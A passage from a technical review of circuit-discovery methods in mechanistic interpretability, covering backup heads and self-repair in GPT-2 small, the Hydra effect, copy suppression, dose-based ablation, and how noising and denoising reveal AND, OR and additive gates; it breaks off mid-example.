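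The full circuit did well on random subsets and whole classes, clearly better than the naive one, but it failed the greedy test. Removing the same few heads from the circuit and the model left a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference, so the circuit was no longer a useful guide to the model. The four sets that the paper lists each contain four to seven heads from several classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets and left them for future work.

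These failures don't necessarily mean that the circuit is missing more backups. The incompleteness score is an absolute value, so it is large whether the model or the circuit does better after the knockout. If a backup were missing, the model would do better than the circuit. If the circuit does better, it more likely lacks heads that work against the right answer.

### ACDC on the same task

The published circuit later became a standard test for automated methods. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 prompts from one of the templates, with a threshold of 0.0575, and recovered nine of the circuit's heads in eight minutes.

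Their appendix is inconsistent about which classes those nine heads came from. One passage lists previous-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, but according to another, the result included no previous-token heads or negative name movers. Neither passage mentions recovering any backup heads.

With a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of the model's 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included previous-token heads and negative name movers, but also many heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of minimising the KL divergence, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. This is expected, because removing a head that opposes the right answer increases the logit difference.

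The testing order is one reason ACDC would tend to miss the backups. ACDC works backwards through the layers and from higher-numbered heads to lower ones, so it tests the direct edges to the output from 11.9, 11.2, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 before the edge from any name mover. All three name movers are still supplying the answer at that point, so these six backups are likely to look dispensable. Only 9.7 and 9.0 come later, and even 9.0, the last of the eight backups, is tested without the name movers only if ACDC has already deleted their edges. The reverse order would test the name movers while six of the backups were still in place, which might give those backups a better chance of being kept.

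Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separated the published circuit's edges from all the others over a range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly the result of guessing. ACDC scored 0.87 with resample ablation and the KL divergence, but 0.59 when it used the logit difference and 0.54 when it used zero ablation. Heads 9.2 and 11.11 count as errors in these scores because they are not in the published circuit, even though that circuit's list of backups ends at an arbitrary 2% cutoff and the circuit failed its own greedy test.

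### Knowing which heads to remove together

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing just one set of three. They could choose that set because they already had a hypothesis about what its heads did. All three attended to the right name, copied it, and had large direct effects on the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that researchers found the backups only through group knockouts guided by hypotheses about function, and that this approach doesn't scale and is no longer standard practice.

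A different grouping of heads could easily have hidden the backup behavior. If Wang and colleagues had selected heads only by the size of their direct effect, whether positive or negative, they would have removed the negative name movers along with the name movers. Losing the negative name movers would have raised the logit difference, offsetting some of the damage from losing the name movers. A small drop in the logit difference would then have had an obvious explanation that didn't involve backups. Wang and colleagues separated the two classes using evidence about what each head copied.

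Measuring direct effects on the output reveals heads that write the answer, but not backups that supply the S-inhibition signal or detect the repeated name. The completeness test covers those earlier steps less directly. If a whole class of heads had strong backups outside the circuit, removing that class would hurt the circuit much more than the full model. Removing all four S-inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of only 0.24, and the gaps between the circuit and the full model were small for whole classes, so the full model must have lost most of its ability too. GPT-2 small therefore doesn't seem to have comparable backups for every step of the task.

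Even a thorough set of class knockouts can only find backups that match the classes researchers have defined. The circuit passed those knockouts but failed when the greedy search removed small sets of heads from different classes. Nothing Wang and colleagues knew about those heads' functions would have suggested knocking them out together.

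## Self-repair on ordinary text, and whether it is an OR gate

After the work on GPT-2 small's name movers, researchers found similar compensation in larger models and on ordinary text. Ablating a component often weakens the answer by less than the component was contributing to it. An OR gate, in which another part of the model can do the same job, can produce this result, but so can other arrangements, including some in which no other part can do that job.

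### Three mechanisms with the same knockout result

In each of these constructed examples, a head P writes 2 towards the right answer, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6.

- Saturation: P and another head each write 2, and a later component passes on their sum up to a cap of 2.6. Removing P leaves 2. Both heads were active all along, and the remaining one writes exactly what it wrote before.
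- Dormant backup: P writes 2 and a later head writes nothing. Without P, the later head writes 1.4.
- Standing opponent: P writes 2, and a later head responds by writing −1.4, so the output is only 0.6. Without P, the later head has nothing to oppose and writes 0, so the output is 0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example with the same proportions.

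| Mechanism | Intact output | Drop without P | Drop without the other head | Drop without both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | +1.4 |
| Dormant backup | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Standing opponent | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | +1.4 |

The cross-interaction is the same in all three cases, so a positive value doesn't prove that a gate is OR-like. Saturation and the dormant backup are OR-like, because either head can supply most of the output. In the third case, the opponent can't supply any of the output. Removing it alone raises the output, and removing both heads lowers the output no more than removing P alone.

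Saturation can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the value 1 and ignores a third that carries 0. Attention weights sum to 1, so suppressing one position moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. The gradient for each position's attention score is also 0, so gradient-based methods underestimate the importance of the components that determine where the head attends. Edin and colleagues correct for this by flattening the attention weights when they compute gradients, which approximates suppressing several positions at once.

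### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its activations with activations from 15 other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top token with its total effect, which is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated.

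For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since an ablation can also damage later layers that use the missing output. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. For ablations in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

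That 70% combines two of the mechanisms above. Some attention layers contributed more after the ablation, as a backup would. But late MLPs, which often lower the top token's score, also lowered it less after a layer promoting that token was ablated. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output y = x + f, where x is the part to be ablated and f is the response of later layers. If f is always −x, then y is 0 whether or not x is present. If f is normally 0 but replaces x when x is missing, then y keeps its full value. Ablating x has no effect in either case, but the model has another way to produce the output only in the second.

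Attention accounted for more of the response when an early layer was ablated. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs opposing the top token less. The clearest statistical evidence for the Hydra effect is therefore mostly evidence of MLPs that already opposed the top token before the ablation.

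The experiment did show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues worked out what one opposing head does. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is a negative name mover on the name task, and it behaves in much the same way on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression. When they removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

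Head 10.7 therefore has a use in the intact model that is unrelated to repairing damage. When the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the head has less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" falls by less than it otherwise would. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, account for 39% of self-repair. They ablated name movers, measured the change in each later component's direct contribution, and divided the two heads' change by the total.

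The backup heads also contributed, by a different mechanism. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and lower its score, while the backup heads attend to it less and so raise its score less. Ablating the name movers reverses both responses. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the right name's score had little effect on most backup heads, so they don't seem to respond simply to whether the model is already predicting the name.

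The negative heads can also be redundant with each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a word, head 11.10 has less left to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. This redundancy could hide the importance of either head in a single knockout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks, and when only one head is ablated. They ablated individual heads in several model families on text from The Pile, a large training dataset, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

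On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before computing its final scores, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, so more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired.

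Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They calculated this for each token, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and describe it as a rough indication. Elsewhere they call the figure a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if 60% of a head's direct effect is repaired, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair. The type of ablation matters too. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, LayerNorm amplified the remaining scores on about 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Freezing the normalization during an ablation removes this source of repair.

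Another source of self-repair was a small number of MLP neurons. Like head 10.7, these neurons normally push against the correct token, but much more weakly. They push less once the other head is ablated, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most helpful neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

Rushing and Nanda don't give an overall share for anti-erasure because they thought small changes to the experiment could alter it considerably. They suspected that around 40% of neurons in the final layer also changed slightly, with many of these changes cancelling out. The most helpful neurons also varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

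Rushing and Nanda also found some evidence of heads that can take over one another's work. GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. These heads also started copying names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same task, and the earliest one does it and writes a signal that makes later heads do less. If the earliest head is missing, a later one takes over. This probably doesn't apply to every task, since Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for previous-token or induction heads. They concluded that self-repair as a whole is unlikely to have a single explanation.

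### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that in self-repair, later components already respond to the signal in the intact model and keep responding in the same proportion when an ablation weakens it. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. If a component contributes −1 before the ablation and 0 afterwards, it could have switched suddenly or changed gradually as the signal weakened.

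To see what happens in between, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

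Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement shown and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. At dose λ, the experimenter sets the activation to

m − λΔ/2

A dose of +1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. If a = 6 and a′ = 2, these doses set the activation to 6, 4 and 2.

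The formula λ = 2(m − v)/Δ converts any replacement value v to a dose. In this example, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the activation well past its value for the opposite answer instead of just removing the signal. Mean ablation is a dose of 0 if the average activation is 4. But for another pair, with activations of 4.7 and 4.5, substituting the same average is a dose of −6. In the real data, doses from mean ablation were as large as 5.1 in absolute value. With resample ablation, substituting an activation from a statement with the same answer changes little, while substituting one from a statement with the opposite answer gives a dose of about −1. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of the apparent noise in self-repair is really this variation in dose.

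They then measured what each later component contributed at each dose. They swapped its activation for the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the matching dose, and recorded how much the right answer's lead over the wrong one fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer. Their proposed law is

contribution(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the response to the core. They call a component with a positive γ a relay and one with a negative γ a counterweight.

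One neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The law predicts contributions of −2.95 at dose +1, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. The measured contributions were about −2.9 at dose +1 and −0.5 at dose −1. The neuron's contribution counts against the right answer at all three doses, but an ordinary ablation would show it rising, which could be mistaken for a backup taking over.

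### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components, mostly single neurons, that the core can influence. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights. That proportion may not hold more widely, because they selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

They fitted the lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch in most of these components, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly a straight line, as the paper acknowledges. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve gave even less. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, so the law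 covers only doses between −1 and +1.

Two other checks suggest that the slopes reflect real connections in the model:

- Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative.
- LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in three prominent neurons. This doesn't contradict the 30% estimate by Rushing and Nanda, because swapping a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting it does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to deletion.

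The paper's broader claim, that the opposition already exists in the intact model, does not follow from a negative slope alone. A neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model has an own value of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. According to the law, it contributes only +0.002 in the intact model, +0.095 at dose 0 and +0.188 at dose −1. The paper counts this neuron as a counterweight, but one would expect the same numbers from a dormant backup that comes on gradually.

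### The indirect-object heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 small's name task. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and created pairs of prompts by exchanging the two names. They then measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, using the roles shown here:

| Head | Role given in the paper | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
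| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour comes from connections already active in the intact model. The evidence is strongest for head 10.7, where it agrees with earlier work on copy suppression. The absolute values of the seven slopes add up to about 1.25, and head 10.7 contributes 0.89 of that total.

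The evidence is weaker for the backups. Only four of the eight identified by Wang and colleagues (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) follow the law. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core, so the core can't affect them. Head 11.6 isn't on Wang and colleagues' list. The reported slopes also don't show whether a head opposed the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.0, for example, has a negative slope even though it copies the right name to the output.

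Head 11.10's response was curved until Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the core. The response then became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, which fits the earlier finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other. Some of the other results depend heavily on the measurement at dose +1. Without it, two of the ten heads no longer passed the test for a nonzero slope, and one earlier head that the core can't influence passed it.

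### What remains of the backup account

The dose experiments make it less likely that backup heads switch on suddenly when the name movers fail. They don't rule out that these heads can replace the name movers, since a head can respond gradually and still supply the answer. A joint knockout tests this better. In the opponent example above, once P is removed, removing the opponent as well causes no further loss, whereas removing a backup loses whatever it has started to supply.

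Wang and colleagues had already done something similar within their circuit. When they removed six backup heads after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell much further. Removing heads that merely opposed the right answer less would not cause that further loss. So some of the self-repair on the name task seems to be OR-like, though the negative heads account for a large part of it.

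Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat this joint knockout, and their core left the third name mover, 10.0, in place. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that doesn't respond to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. On the true-or-false task, their selection method would miss such a component if its output weights had no obvious connection to truth or falsehood.

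They also did not test the law on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied so much. Their dose scale requires pairs of prompts that differ in one known way, and most passages of ordinary text have no such counterpart.

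## Sorting edges into AND, OR and additive by corrupting and restoring

Researchers can run both noising and denoising on matched pairs of prompts, like those in the dose experiments, and each method detects inputs that the other misses. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this mainly as a reason to choose carefully between the two methods, while Chen and colleagues run both and use the differences between the results to label each edge as AND, OR or additive.

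### Two starting states

Noising starts with every input on and turns one off. Denoising starts with every input off and turns one on. For a gate with two inputs, each worth 1, the outputs are:

| Gate | Noising: both on, then one | Denoising: both off, then one | Which detects the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | noising |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | denoising |
| Additive | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | both |

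With two inputs, both experiments end with one input on and the other off. They differ only in whether they compare that state to the one with both inputs on or the one with both off.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that AND structures can arise in transformers when one component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when components work in parallel, as backup heads do. They illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising detects the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring either "Peace" or the head's copy of "Nobel" leaves the other missing.

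Noising and denoising can also give different edge counts for the same mechanism. In this circuit, noising shows that three connections must stay clean: "Nobel" to the head, the head to the neuron, and "Peace" to the neuron. Denoising can recover the answer by restoring only the connections from "Nobel" and "Peace", since the head then produces its clean output.

### The smallest faithful and complete circuits

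Chen and colleagues define a gate as a receiving component and the two or more components that send it their outputs. They classify each gate as AND, OR or additive by how the receiver's effect on the model's output changes when they ablate the senders.

The smallest circuit that would do best on each test follows from these definitions. The smallest faithful circuit has every AND edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each OR gate, because a second edge from the same OR gate doesn't bring the output any closer to the model's. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test has every OR edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each AND gate, because removing one input is enough to turn an AND gate off.

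Suppose a model has one AND gate, one OR gate and one additive gate, each with three inputs. The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit each have 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the nine edges. Only a circuit with all nine edges is both faithful and complete.

This derivation assumes that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output. Chen and colleagues explain in a footnote to an earlier version of the paper that further gates between the two would make it hard to isolate each gate's effect.

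### What three kinds of search should find

Chen and colleagues sort discovery methods into three families and test one from each, including ACDC for greedy search and Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning for learned masks.

The third family, linear estimation, uses gradients in place of ablations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which represents this family here. Like HISP, the gradient-based method in the toy transformer test, EAP multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, but it scores edges instead of components. It then drops the edges with the smallest estimated effects. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

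The predictions for a single gate are:

| Method | AND inputs found by noising | OR inputs found by noising | AND inputs found by denoising | OR inputs found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | all | one | one | all |
| EAP | all | none | none | all |
| Edge Pruning | all | one | one | all |

All three methods should find every additive input in either direction.

ACDC finds only one input of an OR gate under noising, as in the toy transformer, and only one input of an AND gate under denoising, for a similar reason. In the AND case, restoring the first input doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards that edge and leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then turns the gate on, so ACDC keeps that edge. Edge Pruning also keeps only one OR input under noising, and which one depends on the masks' initial values.

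EAP misses both OR inputs under noising because it scores each edge with all the others still in their starting state. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly criticise it for scoring edges without taking into account whether other edges are present.

To check these predictions, Chen and colleagues adapted the toy transformer that Conmy and colleagues built around an OR gate. For an AND gate, the MLP computes ReLU(x + y − 1). With both heads on, the ReLU's input is 1 and its slope is 1, so EAP detects both heads. With both off, the input is −1 and the slope is 0, so EAP detects neither. For the OR gate, the slope is 0 with both heads on and 1 with both off. All three methods behaved as predicted on the toy gates.

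### The combined objective

To recover every type of gate, Chen and colleagues search for a circuit that does well in both directions. For a given number of edges, they minimise the sum of two KL divergences:

- the divergence between the model's output on the clean prompt and its output when the circuit is clean and everything else is corrupted;
- the divergence between the model's output on the corrupted prompt and its output when the circuit is corrupted and everything else is clean.

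The first term is the usual measure of faithfulness. The second is almost the same as the removal test, since corrupting a circuit while leaving everything else clean is one way to remove it. If the output then matches the fully corrupted one, the rest of the model couldn't produce the behaviour without the circuit.

Each method needs a small change to use both directions. ACDC adds the KL increases from noising and denoising and compares the total with its threshold τ. EAP adds two gradient estimates, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. Edge Pruning learns a separate mask for each direction and averages them, because the gradients can interfere when both directions are trained at once. Chen and colleagues say using both directions at most doubles the running time, whereas testing every combination of N components would take 2ᴺ runs.

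With this change, ACDC handles the toy OR gate correctly. If we measure effects by the absolute difference in output instead of the KL divergence, as in the earlier trace, cutting the first head has an effect of 0 in the noising run and 1 in the denoising run. The total of 1 is above a threshold of 0.1, so ACDC keeps the head. It then keeps the second head for the same reason.

Adding the effects from the two directions counts additive edges twice. On the toy gates, an additive edge worth 1 has an effect of 1 in each direction, for a total of 2, while an AND or OR edge has a total of 1. When the number of edges is limited, a method that ranks edges by this total would tend to choose additive edges first.

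### Labelling the edges

Chen and colleagues then compare the noising and denoising circuits to decide each edge's type:

| Edge appears in | Label |
|---|---|
| noising circuit only | AND |
| denoising circuit only | OR |
| both | additive |

With ACDC or Edge Pruning, this rule can mislabel inputs even on a single gate. For a two-input OR gate, noising is predicted to find one input and denoising to find both. The rule then labels the input found by both methods as additive and only the other as OR. It mislabels one input of an AND gate as additive in the same way. EAP avoids this problem because it finds no OR inputs by noising and no AND inputs by denoising. ACDC could avoid it by recording the noising and denoising effects separately during the combined search. That search keeps both OR inputs in place, so each has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1.

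The KL divergence can also make additive edges look like OR edges. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 2 to the logit difference, corrupting one head gives a KL divergence of 0.073. If the model has no preference on the corrupted prompt, restoring one head gives 0.434. With a threshold of 0.1 in both directions, only denoising selects the heads, so the rule labels their edges OR.

The rule also mislabels the inputs to exclusive-or gates as additive. When both inputs are on or both are off, the output is 0, and changing either input turns it to 1, so both directions select the inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't identify exclusive-or gates, but consider three types enough to cover the edges they find.

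They pay more attention to the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes additive edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule labels them AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the rule labels additive edges OR. To find a suitable ratio, they compared a 100-edge noising circuit for the name task with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. They scored each comparison by whether the edges labelled AND and OR responded to removal as those gates should. Across the three methods and three tasks, the best ratios were between 1.03 and 1.12 noising edges per denoising edge, so they assume the two circuits should be the same size.

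If the noising and denoising circuits have exactly the same number of edges, the number of edges found only in one equals the number found only in the other. The numbers of AND and OR labels would then be equal whatever the model contained. The "Nobel Peace" circuit has three edges under noising and two under denoising, which suggests that assuming equal sizes won't always be right.

Chen and colleagues matched the sizes only approximately, and the proportions of AND, OR and additive edges varied with the method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of the three types, while Edge Pruning found mostly additive edges. They attribute the difference to how the methods select edges, so these proportions are not a good estimate of how common OR gates are in GPT-2 small.

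### Removing one edge or two

Chen and colleagues tested the approach in GPT-2 small on three tasks:

- Name task: the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice".
- Greater-than, the task about the war that began in 1517: the corrupted prompt changes 1517 to 1501.
- Agreement: complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". The corrupted prompt has "girl", for which the answer is "herself".

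They first checked the labels on the name task by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. The table shows the remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, and the cross-interaction.

| Label | Both edges kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Neither kept | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
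| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

For the OR pair, removing either edge alone has an effect of 0.01 and removing both has an effect of 0.28, so the cross-interaction is 0.28 − 0.02 = +0.26. The signs of the interactions match those of the ideal gates. This is useful evidence for the labels because the noising and denoising effects of single edges don't directly measure what happens when two edges are missing from an otherwise clean run.

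Using KL divergence weakens the evidence somewhat, because additive heads can also look OR-like under it. In the additive example above, removing one head has about 12% of the effect of removing both. The figure for the measured OR pair is about 4%, which is a stronger pattern, but repeating the test in logits would be more convincing.

### Completeness and faithfulness

Next, Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges. They tested completeness by removing each circuit from the model, so lower accuracy means that the circuit contained more of what the model needed. These are the results for the name task at three of the sizes:

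| Edges removed | Method | Noising circuit | Denoising circuit | Combined circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ACDC | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| 100 | EAP | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | Edge Pruning | 76% | 67% | 66% |
| 1,000 | ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| 1,000 | EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |
| 5,000 | ACDC | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| 5,000 | EAP | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| 5,000 | Edge Pruning | 21% | 11% | 11% |

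In every row, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and Chen and colleagues report the same pattern on the other two tasks. EAP improved most, as the theory predicts, because it finds no OR inputs by noising alone.

Most of the improvement came from denoising. At all six sizes, the combined circuit lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points more than the denoising circuit did, and at one size it lowered accuracy slightly less. Denoising should do well here, because its objective is almost the same as the test. The results therefore show that optimising for removal works, but they are weaker evidence that the circuits contain every backup.

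Chen and colleagues report better evidence in an appendix, where they ran the older completeness test by Wang and colleagues. Averaged over 30 random sets of two to five removed components, the gap between circuit and model was 0.3 for the combined circuits, compared with 1.2 for ACDC, 1.3 for EAP and 1.6 for Edge Pruning. None of the searches optimises for this test directly. Chen and colleagues used the result, rather than to support their method, to argue that the older test is unreliable because its standard deviations were large. For ACDC, the score was 1.1 ± 1.6 with five sets and still 1.2 ± 0.6 with 30.

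The combined circuits were generally about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits, which lack some AND inputs. With EAP, however, the noising circuits were clearly less faithful than the combined ones, probably because they lacked even the one OR input that a faithful circuit needs. In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues concede that without a significant difference in faithfulness, it is "difficult to directly demonstrate" that their circuits are superior. They also concede that their contribution is largely theoretical.

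That concession is consistent with their theory, in which extra OR inputs never make a circuit more faithful. Including these inputs should help with deleting a behaviour, though, and the final version of the paper includes a small experiment on this. Chen and colleagues found circuits for a set of harmful responses and removed them. The model's accuracy on those responses fell from 92.74% to 29.17% with EAP's circuit, 31.44% with Edge Pruning's and 13.21% with the combined circuit. They don't report whether the model kept its other abilities, so the results don't show that the deletion was targeted. *CLUE* (2025), a method for making language models forget selected information, adopts the same combination of noising and denoising.

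### Which heads form the gates

Chen and colleagues also compared the labels ACDC produced on the name task with the head classes identified by Wang and colleagues. Edges in the same OR gate almost always came from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding an S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined different classes, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head. This makes sense if only heads of the same class can replace one another. The comparison also checks the labels without relying on the size of any knockout effect.

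The method classified the edges from the three name movers to the output as additive, even though these heads have the best-known backups in GPT-2 small. This may be because it cuts edges rather than whole heads. When only the edge from a name mover to the output is cut, the backup heads still receive the name mover's signal, so nothing causes them to contribute more. Ablating the whole head would remove that signal too. A gate, as defined here, describes components that feed the same receiver, whereas some of the backups' behaviour depends on one head responding to another.

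### Why stable circuits can be incomplete

If ACDC keeps a random input from each OR gate, repeated runs should produce different circuits, and a method that keeps every input should be more consistent. To test this, Chen and colleagues found 30 circuits with different random seeds and averaged the Hamming distance between pairs, which is the number of edges in only one of the two circuits. The table shows how much lower this average was for the combined circuits than for the noising circuits on the name task.

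| Edges per circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The combined circuits varied less in every case, but the differences were modest. Replacing one edge with another adds 2 to the Hamming distance, so ACDC's distance of 21.8 amounts to about 11 edges in a circuit of 1,000, compared with about 45 for Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues say that variation grows with circuit size as the circuits include more OR gates. Relative to circuit size, though, the difference hardly grew, staying between 1% and 2% of the edges for ACDC and between 4% and 5% for Edge Pruning at all three sizes.

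They treat lower variation between runs as further support for completeness, but a search that misses the same edges every time won't vary at all. On the toy OR gate, EAP's noising scores are always 0 for both heads, so every run misses both and the distance between runs is 0. ACDC with a random testing order finds one head each time, and the average distance is 1, because two runs agree half the time and differ by two edges the other half. EAP is more stable here only because it finds less, while variation like ACDC's can be a sign that a search is choosing between redundant edges.

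Variation can also have causes unrelated to OR gates. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were sensitive to which names appeared in the name task, even though EAP has no explicit random step. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also found instability across the EAP family, but notes that a measure that weighted important edges more heavily might reveal a stable core. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, finds significantly different circuits on new samples of the same kind of data. That paper's own method, CEAP, was at least as consistent as EAP-IG and about equally faithful. The paper attributes the gain to a more principled way of finding important edges, not to recovering redundant ones.

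### Gates in series

Even on idealised gates, the combined method can miss an input when one gate feeds another. Consider this constructed example:

(A1 OR A2) AND (A3 OR A4)

The output is 1 when all four inputs are on. Turning off any one input leaves both OR gates on, so each input's noising effect is 0. When all four are off, turning on any one activates only one OR gate, so the AND gate stays off and each denoising effect is also 0. A method that tests edges one at a time from only these two starting states finds none of the four. EAP also misses them if ReLUs implement the gates as in the toy transformer, because the slope is zero at both starting states.

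Greedy search does better, because the edges it has already discarded change the conditions for later tests. In the noising run, a discarded edge stays off. In the denoising run, it stays on. Testing the inputs in index order gives:

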